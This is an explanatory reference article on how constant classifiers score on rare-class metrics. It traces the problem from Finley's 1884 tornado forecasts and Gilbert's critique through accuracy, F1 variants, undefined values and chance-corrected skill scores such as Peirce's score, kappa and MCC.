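# Rare-class metrics and the classifier that always gives the same answer

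## What a score on a rare class is made of

Rare-class evaluation measures how well a system detects something that seldom occurs, such as a fraudulent payment or a tumour on a scan. The cases the system is meant to detect form the positive class, and all others form the negative class. When positives are rare, a system that labels every case negative is right nearly every time, and it scores well on several popular metrics although it has detected nothing. The first substantial argument about this problem began in 1884, over the tornado forecasts of Sergeant John P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps.

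### Finley's forecasts and Gilbert's reply

Twice a day from March to May 1884, Finley studied the surface weather map and declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States either favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Most forecasts covered eight hours, though in May the morning forecast covered sixteen. For scoring, he treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado, which came true if a funnel-shaped cloud passed clearly within the district during the forecast period. He published the results that July in the *American Meteorological Journal*. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode in the journal *Weather and Forecasting*, added the months together in one table:

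| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley scored his forecasts by the percentage that came true. He correctly forecast a tornado 28 times and no tornado 2,680 times, so 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%, were correct. Finley's paper printed the percentages, and Murphy found no comment on the results anywhere in its text, though later accounts often say Finley claimed great accuracy.

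Two months later Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, replied in the same journal. He wrote that anyone could equal or beat Finley's percentages "without any study of the meteorological record" by predicting no tornado for every district and every period. Such a forecaster would have been wrong on the 51 occasions when a tornado came and right on the other 2,752, a score of 98.2%.

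Gilbert's imaginary forecaster is a constant classifier, a system that gives the same answer whatever the input. It follows the always-negative rule, answering "no" every time. The always-positive rule, which answers "yes" every time, would have been right in 51 of Finley's 2,803 cases, or 1.8%.

### The measures, worked from Finley's counts

A confusion matrix, which meteorologists usually call a contingency table, is a table that compares a system's answers with what really happened. Its four cells are still the starting point for evaluating detectors. *Event Detection in Videos* (Zakharova, Bouwmans and colleagues, 2026) uses them for systems that look for fires or intruders in camera footage. A true positive (TP) is an event that the system detects, and a false positive (FP) is a detection when there was no event. A false negative (FN) is an event that the system misses. A true negative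 (TN) is a case with no event and no detection. Finley had 28 true positives, 72 false positives, 23 false negatives and 2,680 true negatives.

The basic measures all come from these counts. They differ in what they divide by.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Finley's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π) | Share of all cases that are positive | (TP + FN) / all cases | 51 / 2,803 = 1.8% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the system gets right | (TP + TN) / all cases | 2,708 / 2,803 = 96.6% |
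| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of positive cases that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 28 / 51 = 54.9% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | Share of negative cases that the system leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 2,680 / 2,752 = 97.4% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 28 / 100 = 28.0% |

The TPR is also called recall or sensitivity. Meteorologists call it the hit rate or the probability of detection, and they call the false positive rate, which is one minus the TNR, the "false alarm rate". That is easy to confuse with the "false alarm ratio", which is one minus precision. Both count Finley's 72 false alarms, but they divide by different totals. The false alarm rate divides by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, which gives 2.6%. The false alarm ratio divides by his 100 tornado forecasts, which gives 72%, so a reader who sees only the low false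 alarm rate could easily miss that most of his tornado forecasts were wrong.

### Why the constant forecast came out ahead

Accuracy is a weighted average of TPR and TNR, and prevalence sets the weights:

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR

For Finley this is 0.018 × 0.549 + 0.982 × 0.974, or about 0.010 + 0.956. Almost all of his score came from correctly forecasting no tornado. The tornadoes he predicted contributed about one percentage point, and could have contributed at most 1.8. If he had predicted all 51 tornadoes with the same 72 false alarms, his accuracy would have risen to 97.4%, which is still below that of the constant forecast.

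Finley and the constant forecaster agree on 2,703 cases and differ only on the 100 where Finley forecast a tornado. Finley was right in 28 of those and the constant forecaster was right in the other 72, so Finley finishes with 44 fewer correct forecasts. For any confusion matrix, a system's lead in accuracy over the always-negative rule is (TP − FP) divided by the number of cases. A detector therefore beats the rule only if more than half of its alarms are correct, a precision above 50%.

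Finley's separate results for each month and forecast length bear this out. The figures below follow from the counts that Murphy reprints.

| Period | Forecasts | Tornado forecasts | Correct tornado forecasts | Finley's accuracy | Accuracy of "no tornado" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8 hours | 771 | 43 | 6 (14%) | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8 hours | 934 | 25 | 11 (44%) | 98.2% | 98.5% |
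| May, 8 hours | 558 | 10 | 8 (80%) | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16 hours | 540 | 22 | 3 (14%) | 95.2% | 98.1% |

Gilbert wrote that the constant forecast would win in every period Finley had published. On these counts it loses once, in the eight-hour forecasts for May, the only set in which most of Finley's tornado forecasts came true. (If May counts as a single period, the constant forecast wins there too, by 97.8% to 96.9%.)

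Finley could even have raised his accuracy by throwing away tornado forecasts at random. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, gives an example in which a coin toss cancels about half of them, leaving 51, the same as the number of tornadoes. Hits fall from 28 to 14, false alarms fall from 72 to 37, and misses rise from 23 to 37. The forecasts are plainly worse, but their accuracy rises from 96.6% to 97.4%.

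### Forecasts of unequal difficulty

Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the passage in which Gilbert explains the problem. Gilbert thought the forecasts showed encouraging progress, but he objected to the scoring. Tornadoes were very rare in any one district, yet Finley had counted forecasts of a tornado and forecasts of none together "as of equal difficulty". A correct "no tornado", which took no knowledge of the weather, therefore added as much to the total as a correct "tornado", which took a good deal.

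Finley held that both kinds of forecast required careful study, and the meteorologist H. Allen Hazen later gave an argument that supports him. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), Hazen pointed out that tornadoes tend to come on perhaps 50 special days a year. On such a day an untrained observer might think a tornado equally likely in every district, so a forecaster who can tell which districts will escape has shown real knowledge. This seems right, and some of Finley's 2,680 correct negatives were probably hard to get. But his total mixes them with the easy ones from calm days, and neither accuracy nor TNR can separate the two. A score for the special days alone would come closer to measuring the skill Hazen described.

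The mathematician M. H. Doolittle thought that Gilbert had not gone far enough. In 1888, as Murphy recounts, he argued that the fallacy lay in averaging the success rates of unlike kinds of prediction at all, and that correcting for chance only made it harder to see that the average was worthless. If Doolittle was right, the figures for tornadoes and for quiet periods should be kept separate. He still proposed a score of his own, as Gilbert and the logician C. S. Peirce also did within six months of Finley's paper. *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) places this work early in the history of statistics, some 15 to 20 years before Francis Galton and Karl Pearson made their main contributions to analyzing such tables.

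### The information in Finley's forecasts

Accuracy understates how useful Finley's forecasts were. He predicted 28 of 51 tornadoes. The always-negative rule predicts none, so its TPR is zero. Its TNR is 100% only because it never predicts a tornado. Its precision is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

One way to test whether a forecast carries information is to compare how often the event follows it with how often the event follows the opposite forecast. The meteorologist Köppen proposed this test and in 1893 applied it to Finley's figures. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, or 0.9%. The risk was about 33 times as high after a tornado forecast, so people learned something about the risk from hearing Finley's forecasts. They learned nothing from hearing "no tornado" from the constant forecaster, who always gave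 that forecast, so the risk after it was still the overall 1.8%.

Finley's 28 hits were far more than chance would produce. Stephenson calculated that 100 tornado forecasts issued at random among the same 2,803 cases would be expected to get 100 × 51 / 2,803 hits, or a little under two. He concluded that Finley had real skill, but added that skill does not imply that the forecasts were useful to anybody. Their usefulness depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much a warning can prevent. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, an Army general ordered an end to tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed that a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado.

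### What counts as a case

All of these numbers depend on how Finley defined a "case", which he decided before he issued any forecast. He chose one district during one forecast period, and a different choice would have given a different table. Hazen complained that a tornado five miles outside the district named in the forecast counted twice against the forecaster, once as a false alarm and once as a miss. Five tornadoes in one district counted only once.

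The count of true negatives is especially easy to change. If Finley had cut each district in half and forecast for each half separately, he would have had about 5,600 cases. Assuming that each tornado struck only one half, there would still have been 51 positives, and the constant forecast would have scored 99.1% instead of 98.2% for the same weather. Zakharova and colleagues give a modern example of the same difficulty, a camera system that counts the people who enter a scene. A person who leaves and comes back is two events if the system counts entrances and one if it counts new people, so the number has no clear meaning until the designers choose which to count.

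The record of what happened can also be wrong. Finley relied on more than 800 reporting stations, but he admitted that they were too few to cover the districts and their reports were incomplete. He forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as observers reported, and Stephenson attributes most of that excess to the sparse network of stations. If so, some of the 72 false alarms were tornadoes that nobody reported, and Finley's true precision was higher than 28%. Some of the 2,680 correct negatives must also have been unreported tornadoes, which would make his TPR look better than it was. We can't tell from the table alone which error is larger.

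### The question to ask of a score

Weather services now judge tornado warnings by measures that leave out quiet days. The US National Weather Service sets goals for probability of detection, false alarm ratio and warning lead time. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025) found that the service had met its false alarm goal in 9 of the last 12 years but had consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time. A single accuracy figure would have hidden that shortfall, since almost any warning service is right about almost all quiet days. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment*, which covers Canada, likewise calculates probability of detection and false alarm ratio from a contingency table.

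Reports of Finley's own work were less careful. In May 1886 the New Zealand Times' *Predicting Tornadoes* reported that of 3,228 "predictions of tornadoes" in 1884, 3,201 had come true. The same paragraph gives 18 successes in 38 predictions that tornadoes would occur, so the larger figure almost certainly refers to forecasts of no tornado. On those 3,228 cases, a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have given the same answers as Finley, with the same 99.2% success rate. A reader can check a high score on a rare class as Gilbert did, by working out what score a system that ignored its input would have got.

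## Working out what a constant answer scores on each metric

Gilbert's check works for any metric that comes from a confusion matrix. The prevalence π fixes all four counts of a constant classifier, so its score follows from the metric's formula. Among n cases, πn are positive and (1 − π)n are negative:

| Rule | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | 0 | 0 | πn | (1 − π)n |
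| Always positive | πn | (1 − π)n | 0 | 0 |

### From counts to scores

The always-negative rule has an accuracy of 1 − π and a recall of 0. Its precision is undefined because it flags nothing. The always-positive rule has a recall of 1, and its accuracy and precision are both π because it flags every case.

F1 and the Jaccard index leave out true negatives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays near the lower of the two, and in counts it equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The Jaccard index is TP / (TP + FP + FN). Meteorologists call it the threat score or critical success index. Both are 0 for the always-negative rule. For the always-positive rule they are:

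F1 = 2πn / (2πn + (1 − π)n) = 2π / (1 + π)

Jaccard = πn / (πn + (1 − π)n) = π

The Jaccard index equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two metrics always rank systems in the same order. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, gives Finley's forecasts a threat score (another name for the Jaccard index) of 23%. His F1 is 0.371. Always predicting a tornado would have scored 1.8% on the threat score and 0.036 on F1, and never predicting one would have scored 0 on both, so Finley beats both constant forecasts on these metrics.

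Evaluators can also compute F1 for each class, treating that class as positive, and then combine the results. Macro F1 is the plain mean of the class scores. Weighted F1 is the mean weighted by each class's share of the cases. Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes before applying the formula. If every case has one correct class and the system gives one answer, each mistake is a false positive for the class it chose and a false negative for the class it missed. The total false positives and total false negatives then each equal the number of mistakes, so micro F1 equals accuracy.

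Under the always-negative rule, the positive class has an F1 of 0. The negative class has an F1 of 2(1 − π) / (2 − π), which is the always-positive formula with 1 − π in place of π. Macro F1 is half the negative-class F1, and weighted F1 is the negative-class F1 multiplied by 1 − π.

| Metric | Always negative | Always positive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, micro F1 | 1 − π | π |
| Precision | undefined (0/0) | π |
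| Recall | 0 | 1 |
| F1 | 0 | 2π / (1 + π) |
| Jaccard index | 0 | π |
| Macro F1 | (1 − π) / (2 − π) | π / (1 + π) |
| Weighted F1 | 2(1 − π)² / (2 − π) | 2π² / (1 + π) |

At four prevalences these formulas give:

| Rule | Metric | π = 1% | π = 10% | π = 50% | π = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | Accuracy, micro F1 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| | Precision | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
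| | Recall, F1, Jaccard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Macro F1 | 0.497 | 0.474 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| | Weighted F1 | 0.985 | 0.853 | 0.333 | 0.018 |
| Always positive | Accuracy, micro F1, precision, Jaccard | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| | Recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | F1 | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.667 | 0.947 |
| | Macro F1 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.333 | 0.474 |
| | Weighted F1 | 0.0002 | 0.018 | 0.333 | 0.853 |

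Fβ, a generalization of F1, gives recall more weight when β is above 1, which also raises the always-positive rule's score. That score is (1 + β²)π / (1 + β²π). With β = 2 and a prevalence π of 10%, it is 0.357, about twice the F1 of 0.182.

### The screening example

The rest of this reference uses a screening example that Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) constructed in *Performance metrics in machine learning*. Of its 10,000 cases, 100 are positive. The screening model has a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95, so it finds 80 of the 100 positives and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 negatives. That leaves 20 false negatives and 9,405 true negatives.

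| Metric | Screening model | Always negative | Always positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, micro F1 | 0.949 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Precision | 0.139 | undefined | 0.010 |
| Recall | 0.800 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.237 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Jaccard index | 0.134 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Macro F1 | 0.605 | 0.497 | 0.010 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.966 | 0.985 | 0.0002 |

The model scores lower than the always-negative rule on both accuracy and weighted F1, but it is still useful. If the cases are patients, a clinic that followed up the 575 people the model flags would find 80 of the 100 who are ill while examining fewer than 6% of all patients.

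### When a detector beats "always negative" on accuracy

Finley lost to the constant forecast because fewer than half of his tornado forecasts were correct. A short subtraction proves that every detector faces the same condition. A detector's accuracy is (TP + TN) / n. The always-negative rule is right on every negative case, and the negatives number TN + FP, so the rule's accuracy is (TN + FP) / n. The difference is:

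(TP + TN) / n − (TN + FP) / n = (TP − FP) / n

The detector is ahead only if TP is greater than FP, which is the same as a precision above one half.

For the screening model, TP − FP is 80 − 495, or −415, so its accuracy is 4.15 percentage points lower than that of always answering negative. In an example from Google's machine-learning course, a model ties with the constant answer. It classifies 100 tumours, 9 of them malignant, and gets 91 right, as would a model that called every tumour benign. According to Google's lesson on precision and recall, the model flagged two tumours as malignant, one of them correctly, and missed the other eight malignant tumours. Its precision is therefore 0.5, and TP − FP is 1 − 1, or 0.

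The condition TP > FP is very hard to meet when positives are rare. It requires the ratio of TPR to the false positive rate to exceed (1 − π) / π, which is 99 at a prevalence of 1%. The screening model's ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. To beat the constant answer with the same TPR, the model would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to below about 0.8%. Even a model that found all 100 positives would only tie with the constant answer if it also produced 100 false positives among the 9,900 negatives.

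If positives are the majority, always answering positive is more accurate than always answering negative. A detector's accuracy exceeds that of the always-positive rule by (TN − FN) / n, so the detector is more accurate only if it has more true negatives than false negatives.

### F1 and the always-positive rule

Google's course advises preferring F1 to accuracy when classes are imbalanced. This works well in the screening example, where the model scores 0.237 and the always-positive rule scores 0.020. Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, explain the appeal of leaving out true negatives. Most web pages are irrelevant to most searches, so accuracy gives too much credit to a system that returns nothing. They argue that giving negatives less weight in the accuracy formula would not solve the problem, because false alarms would also count for less.

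The always-negative rule scores 0 on F1, so the always-positive rule is the baseline a classifier should beat. Flagging cases at random does no better than flagging all of them. A rule that flags each case with probability p has an expected recall of p and an expected precision of π, the share of cases that are positive, which gives an F1 of about 2pπ / (p + π). This rises with p, so it is highest when p is 1 and the rule flags every case.

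Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, turned this reasoning into a general baseline. They consider every rule that flags a random sample of a fixed size, work out the expected score for each size, and take the best. For most common metrics, the best rule is to flag every case, none, or all but one. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no rule that ignores its input has a higher expected score than this baseline, provided the metric does not depend on the order of the cases.

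A detector can carry real information and still fall short of this baseline. Take 100 positives and 100 negatives, and a detector with a TPR of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.3. It has 60 true positives, 40 misses and 30 false alarms:

F1 = 120 / (120 + 30 + 40) = 0.632

The always-positive rule scores 0.667 on the same cases. Yet 67% of the cases the detector flags are positive, compared with 36% of those it doesn't flag, so its answers are clearly informative. Its accuracy is 0.65, compared with 0.50 for either constant rule.

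Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 formula by TP gives 2 / (2 + (FP + FN) / TP). A detector therefore beats the always-positive rule exactly when it makes fewer mistakes per true positive, (FP + FN) / TP, than there are negatives per positive in the data. On a balanced set the limit is 1, and this detector exceeds it with 70 / 60, or 1.17. At a prevalence of 90% the limit falls to one mistake for every nine true positives. At 1% the limit is 99, and the screening model is well below it at 6.4.

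Flach and Kull give a quicker test, which is that any model whose precision or recall is below π scores lower than the always-positive rule. A model can pass this test and still score lower, as the detector above does with a precision of 0.667 and a recall of 0.6 at a prevalence of 0.5.

Van de Bijl and colleagues found the same thing with standard methods on real data. The Cleveland heart disease dataset has 303 patients, 139 of them ill, so the always-positive rule has an F1 of 0.629. The researchers trained five common algorithms with default settings on 90% of the patients and tested them on the rest. Two of them, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours, did worse than the constant rule on F1 and the Jaccard index. The test set held only about 30 patients, so chance may explain part of the shortfall. Van de Bijl and colleagues call such a result a major warning sign and question how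 much the model has learned from the data. The result does need explaining, but the 0.632 detector shows that a model can learn from the data and still score below the constant rule. Such a model may only need a lower decision threshold.

Readers can also use the formula to catch errors in published numbers. The text of *The Dutch Draw* gives a baseline of 0.629 for a different dataset, about bank marketing. In that dataset, 5,289 of 45,211 cases are positive, so the baseline is 0.209, which matches the paper's own table.

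An F1 score with no prevalence beside it is therefore hard to judge. Baygin and colleagues kept TP at 90, FN at 10 and FP at 10 while they raised the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stayed at 0.900 throughout. The always-positive score, added here from the formula, did not:

| True negatives | Prevalence | F1 of the detector | F1 of "always positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 0.900 | 0.952 |
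| 10 | 83.3% | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 47.6% | 0.900 | 0.645 |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 0.900 | 0.165 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.900 | 0.020 |

The same 0.900 is worse than a constant answer in the top two rows and excellent in the bottom one.

### Which class counts as positive

Swapping which class is called positive leaves accuracy unchanged but can change F1 substantially. Baygin and colleagues show this with 1,000 cases, 50 of them in the rare class. The classifier finds 40 of the 50 and raises 20 false alarms. With the rare class as positive, F1 is 80 / 110, or 0.727. If the common class is positive instead, the same predictions give 930 true positives and an F1 of 1,860 / 1,890, or 0.984.

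The higher F1 is the smaller improvement over a constant answer. The always-positive rule scores 0.095 when the rare class is positive, so the classifier's 0.727 is a large improvement. With the common class as positive, the rule scores 0.974 and the classifier beats it by only 0.010. After the same swap, the screening model's F1 is 0.973, which is lower than the 0.995 a system would get by calling every case negative. Advice to use F1 for imbalanced data is therefore safe only when the positive class is the rare one.

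It's easy to make this choice by accident. scikit-learn's *precision_recall_fscore_support*, a widely used Python function, has a "binary" setting that reports results only for the class labeled 1, unless the user names another. This setting is due to become the default in version 1.12. With it, a dataset that codes healthy patients as 1 and ill patients as 0 will produce the flattering score.

### Choosing an average

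Averaging over classes removes the need to name a positive class, but the score depends heavily on the kind of average. Baygin and colleagues scored a single set of predictions on 1,000 cases in three classes, with 800 in class A, 150 in B and 50 in C. The classifier's F1 was 0.944 on A, 0.733 on B and 0.444 on C. The last column below, again calculated from the formulas, is for a system that answers "A" every time.

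| Average | Classifier | Always "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 (accuracy) | 0.890 | 0.800 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.888 | 0.711 |
| Macro F1 | 0.707 | 0.296 |

Only macro F1 drops far enough to reveal the trouble with class C. It also limits a constant answer's score to at most 1/K on a task with K classes, because a constant answer has an F1 of 0 on all but one of them. On a two-class task with a rare positive class, the always-negative rule gets a macro F1 just under 0.5, which a reader should treat as the floor.

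Weighted F1 can go up when a system makes an additional mistake, as Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, the always-negative rule has a weighted F1 of 0.333. If one more negative case is added and the system wrongly flags it as positive, the F1 of the negative class falls from 0.667 to 0.645. But that class now makes up 11 of the 21 cases instead of half, so weighted F1 rises to 0.338. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

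Two different formulas share the name macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. The screening model scores 0.605 with the first and 0.689 with the second. Opitz examined 42 papers describing classification contests in SemEval, an annual series of language-technology competitions, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. At least one team trained its system with one version of macro F1 and discovered that the organisers were scoring with the other.

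Micro F1 also depends on which classes enter the average, and it equals accuracy only when all of them do. Scikit-learn lets users leave out a "negative class", in which case the always-negative rule has no true positives among the remaining classes and scores 0. A "micro F1" of 0.99 on a rare-event task could therefore be an excellent result or no better than a constant answer.

### Undefined values

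The always-negative rule has undefined precision, and researchers disagree about whether its F1 is also undefined. Van de Bijl and colleagues say it is, because they calculate F1 from precision. Baygin and colleagues calculate F1 directly from the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, which gives 0 as long as the data contain at least one positive. The tables above use the count formula.

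When a formula comes to 0/0, scikit-learn returns 0 with a warning by default, but the user can choose 1 instead, or "not a number", which drops the value from any average. On the screening data, the always-negative rule has a precision of 0.99 for the negative class and an undefined precision for the positive class. Its macro precision is therefore 0.495 if the software fills in 0, but 0.995 if it fills in 1 and 0.990 if it drops the missing value, even though the rule finds no positive cases.

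Empty classes cause a similar problem. In a small test by Baygin and colleagues, one of three classes appeared in neither the data nor the predictions. Macro F1 was 0.667 when the software averaged only the two classes that appeared, and 0.444 when they set it to average all three.

The effect can be much larger when an evaluator scores many small batches and averages the results. Suppose a monitoring system gets a separate F1 for each of 100 days, and positives occur on only 5 of them. On the other 95 days, a system that correctly flags nothing has an F1 of 0/0. Counting 0/0 as 1 gives the always-negative rule an average of 0.95. Counting it as 0 lowers that average to 0, but then a perfect detector averages only 0.05. Adding up the counts from all 100 days before calculating F1 avoids the problem, since the total includes some positives.

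### Flagging one certain case

A system can avoid an undefined precision by flagging a single case. Suppose a detector for the screening data flags only the case it rates most likely to be positive, and that case is positive. Its precision is 1.0, even though it misses 99 of the 100 positives. Its accuracy is 0.9901, higher than that of both the always-negative rule and the screening model, because it has one true positive and no false positives.

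The detector's precision of 1 is misleading, as its low recall (0.01) and F1 (2 / 101, or 0.0198) show. The always-positive rule has a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 1 on the same data, and it gets the same F1 because swapping precision and recall doesn't change the score. A claim of perfect precision should therefore come with the number of cases the system flagged and the number of positives it missed.

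## Scores that give a constant answer no credit

A metric can have the comparison with an unskilled system built into it. The usual method is to subtract the score that such a system would get, then divide by the most that any system could gain over it:

skill = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

A system that only matches the baseline gets 0, and a perfect system gets 1.

Finley's skill score depends heavily on the baseline. His accuracy was 96.6%. Measured against the 98.2% accuracy of always forecasting no tornado, his skill is −0.86. Most scores of this type instead use a chance baseline, which is the average accuracy of a forecaster who issues the same number of tornado forecasts but places them at random. Finley issued 100. If they were placed at random, about 98 would be false alarms, and accuracy would average only 94.7%. Against that baseline, Finley's skill is 0.355.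 A positive score of this kind shows that a system's answers carry information, even if a constant answer would be more accurate.

### Three scores for Finley's forecasts

Gilbert began with the ratio now called the threat score or Jaccard index. As Murphy recounts, he thought it fell short because it depends on how common the event is. It gives 0.228 for Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.966 for his forecasts of no tornado. From the top and bottom of the ratio, Gilbert then subtracted the 1.82 hits expected by chance:

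(28 − 1.82) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.82) = 0.216

He called the result the "ratio of success". It is also 0.216 when "no tornado" is the positive class, so swapping the classes can't raise it.

Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a fraction *i* of the forecasts and that somebody guessing at random had made the rest. If the guesser forecasts a tornado with probability *q*, then:

TPR = i + (1 − i)q

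false positive rate = (1 − i)q

Peirce measured success by *i*, the difference between the two rates. For Finley it is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. A forecaster who was infallible 52.3% of the time, and forecast tornadoes at random on 5.5% of the remaining occasions, would on average produce Finley's table.

Doolittle argued in 1885 that success depends both on the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast and on the share of his tornado forecasts that came true. He corrected each share for chance and multiplied the results. This gives Peirce's difference times the difference between the two tornado rates that Köppen later compared (0.280 and 0.009). The meteorologist Clayton proposed the second difference as a separate score in 1927. For Finley's forecasts, Doolittle's measure is 0.523 × 0.271 = 0.142.

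### Why they differ so much

All these scores start from the same quantity, TP × TN − FP × FN, which is 73,384 for Finley. It is zero if a tornado is equally likely after either forecast. It is also zero for any constant answer, since the always-negative rule has no TP or FP and the always-positive rule has no TN or FN. The scores differ in how they use this number.

Peirce's score divides it by 51 × 2,752, the number of tornado cases times the number of cases without one. Each missed tornado lowers the score by 1/51 and each false alarm by only 1/2,752, so all 72 false alarms together lower Finley's score by 0.026. Gilbert's score counts false alarms in the same total as hits and misses, and they make up more than half of its denominator. Doolittle's score is the lowest because it multiplies two fractions. Because it is also a square, it doesn't show the direction of the relationship, and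 Doolittle himself showed that a forecaster who was wrong every time would get a perfect 1.

Values from different scores therefore can't be compared, even though each runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfection. But the evidence that Finley had skill is the same whichever score is used. In *Equitability Revisited*, Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) calculated that random forecasts, with the same number of tornado forecasts, would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁹ of doing as well as his.

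### The same scores under present names

Later researchers reinvented most of these measures under new names. In the table, D is TP × TN − FP × FN, and C is the number of hits expected by chance, (TP + FP)(TP + FN) / n.

| Score | Formula | Finley | Screening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert's ratio of success, or equitable threat score | (TP − C) / (TP + FP + FN − C) | 0.216 | 0.126 |
| Peirce's score, Youden's J or informedness | TPR + TNR − 1 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
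| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 0.761 | 0.875 |
| Clayton's score | D / [(TP + FP)(FN + TN)] | 0.271 | 0.137 |
| Doolittle's 1885 score | Peirce's score × Clayton's score | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | D / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.377 | 0.321 |
| Cohen's kappa, or Heidke skill score | 2D / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)] | 0.355 | 0.224 |

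Balanced accuracy is Peirce's score rescaled to (1 + J) / 2, so a constant answer gets 0.5. MCC is the ordinary correlation between the system's answers and the truth, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Its square is Doolittle's 1885 score, but MCC keeps the sign, so a system that is always wrong gets −1. A constant answer makes the MCC formula 0/0, which evaluators usually count as 0.

Kappa is accuracy corrected for chance, calculated above as 0.355 for Finley. Psychologists know it as a measure of agreement between two raters. Doolittle derived it in 1888 while criticizing Gilbert, and added that "it is not maintained that it has any scientific value".

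Opitz explains informedness as a betting game. A player stakes one coin on every case, and a correct answer pays fair odds, which are the total number of cases divided by the number in the correct class. In the screening data, a correct "positive" pays 100 coins and a correct "negative" about 1.01. A player who follows the screening model collects 80 × 100 = 8,000 coins for the true positives and 9,500 for the true negatives. Subtracting the 10,000 coins staked leaves winnings of 7,500, or 0.75 per bet. A player who gives the same answer every time, whether "positive" or "negative", collects exactly 10,000 coins and wins nothing.

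### Equitability

In 1992 the meteorologists Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy named the property these scores were meant to have. They called a score equitable if every random forecaster, including one who always gives the same answer, has the same expected score, usually zero. They also required the score to be a weighted sum of the four counts, with weights that depend on the table only through the base rate. Only Peirce's score and rescaled versions of it meet both requirements.

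Hogan and colleagues argue that only the requirement of equal scores matters. Without it, a forecaster with some skill can rank below one who guesses, just as the detector with an F1 of 0.632 ranked below the always-positive rule. They see no comparable reason to require a weighted sum. Without that requirement, kappa is also equitable, and so is MCC if 0/0 counts as 0.

The equitable threat score fails even this looser test. Take four cases, two of them positive, and a forecaster who flags two at random:

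| Hits | Probability | Equitable threat score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/6 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Expected score | | 1/9 | 0 |

The equitable threat score has hits in its denominator, so a lucky guess raises the score more than an unlucky one lowers it. Random guessing therefore averages above 0, which is the score for always saying yes or always saying no. Because this makes the score inequitable, Hogan and colleagues recommend the name "Gilbert skill score". They call it "asymptotically equitable" because guessing's average advantage shrinks as the sample grows. The advantage is below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 cases, and 0.0001 on a table like Finley's, so it rarely affects a result in practice.

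Some other scores have a much larger problem. The odds ratio skill score is nominally zero for chance forecasts, but at a base rate of 2% and with 1,000 cases, the expected score of random forecasts is about −0.5. It comes within 0.01 of zero only above about 25,000 cases. The same paper gives a rule of thumb that such scores need enough data for chance alone to produce at least ten hits.

Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no score in a wide class of scores for probability forecasts can be both equitable and proper. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

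### Marzban's different use of the word

*Sensitivity of Several Performance Measures to Displacement Error, Bias, and Event Frequency* (Baldwin and Kain, 2006) reports that Caren Marzban analyzed over a dozen measures in 1998 and found none equitable for rare events under realistic conditions. He called a measure inequitable if forecasters could get their best score by predicting the event more or less often than it occurs. Gandin and Murphy used the word differently, so his result doesn't contradict theirs, even though Peirce's score was among the measures he analyzed.

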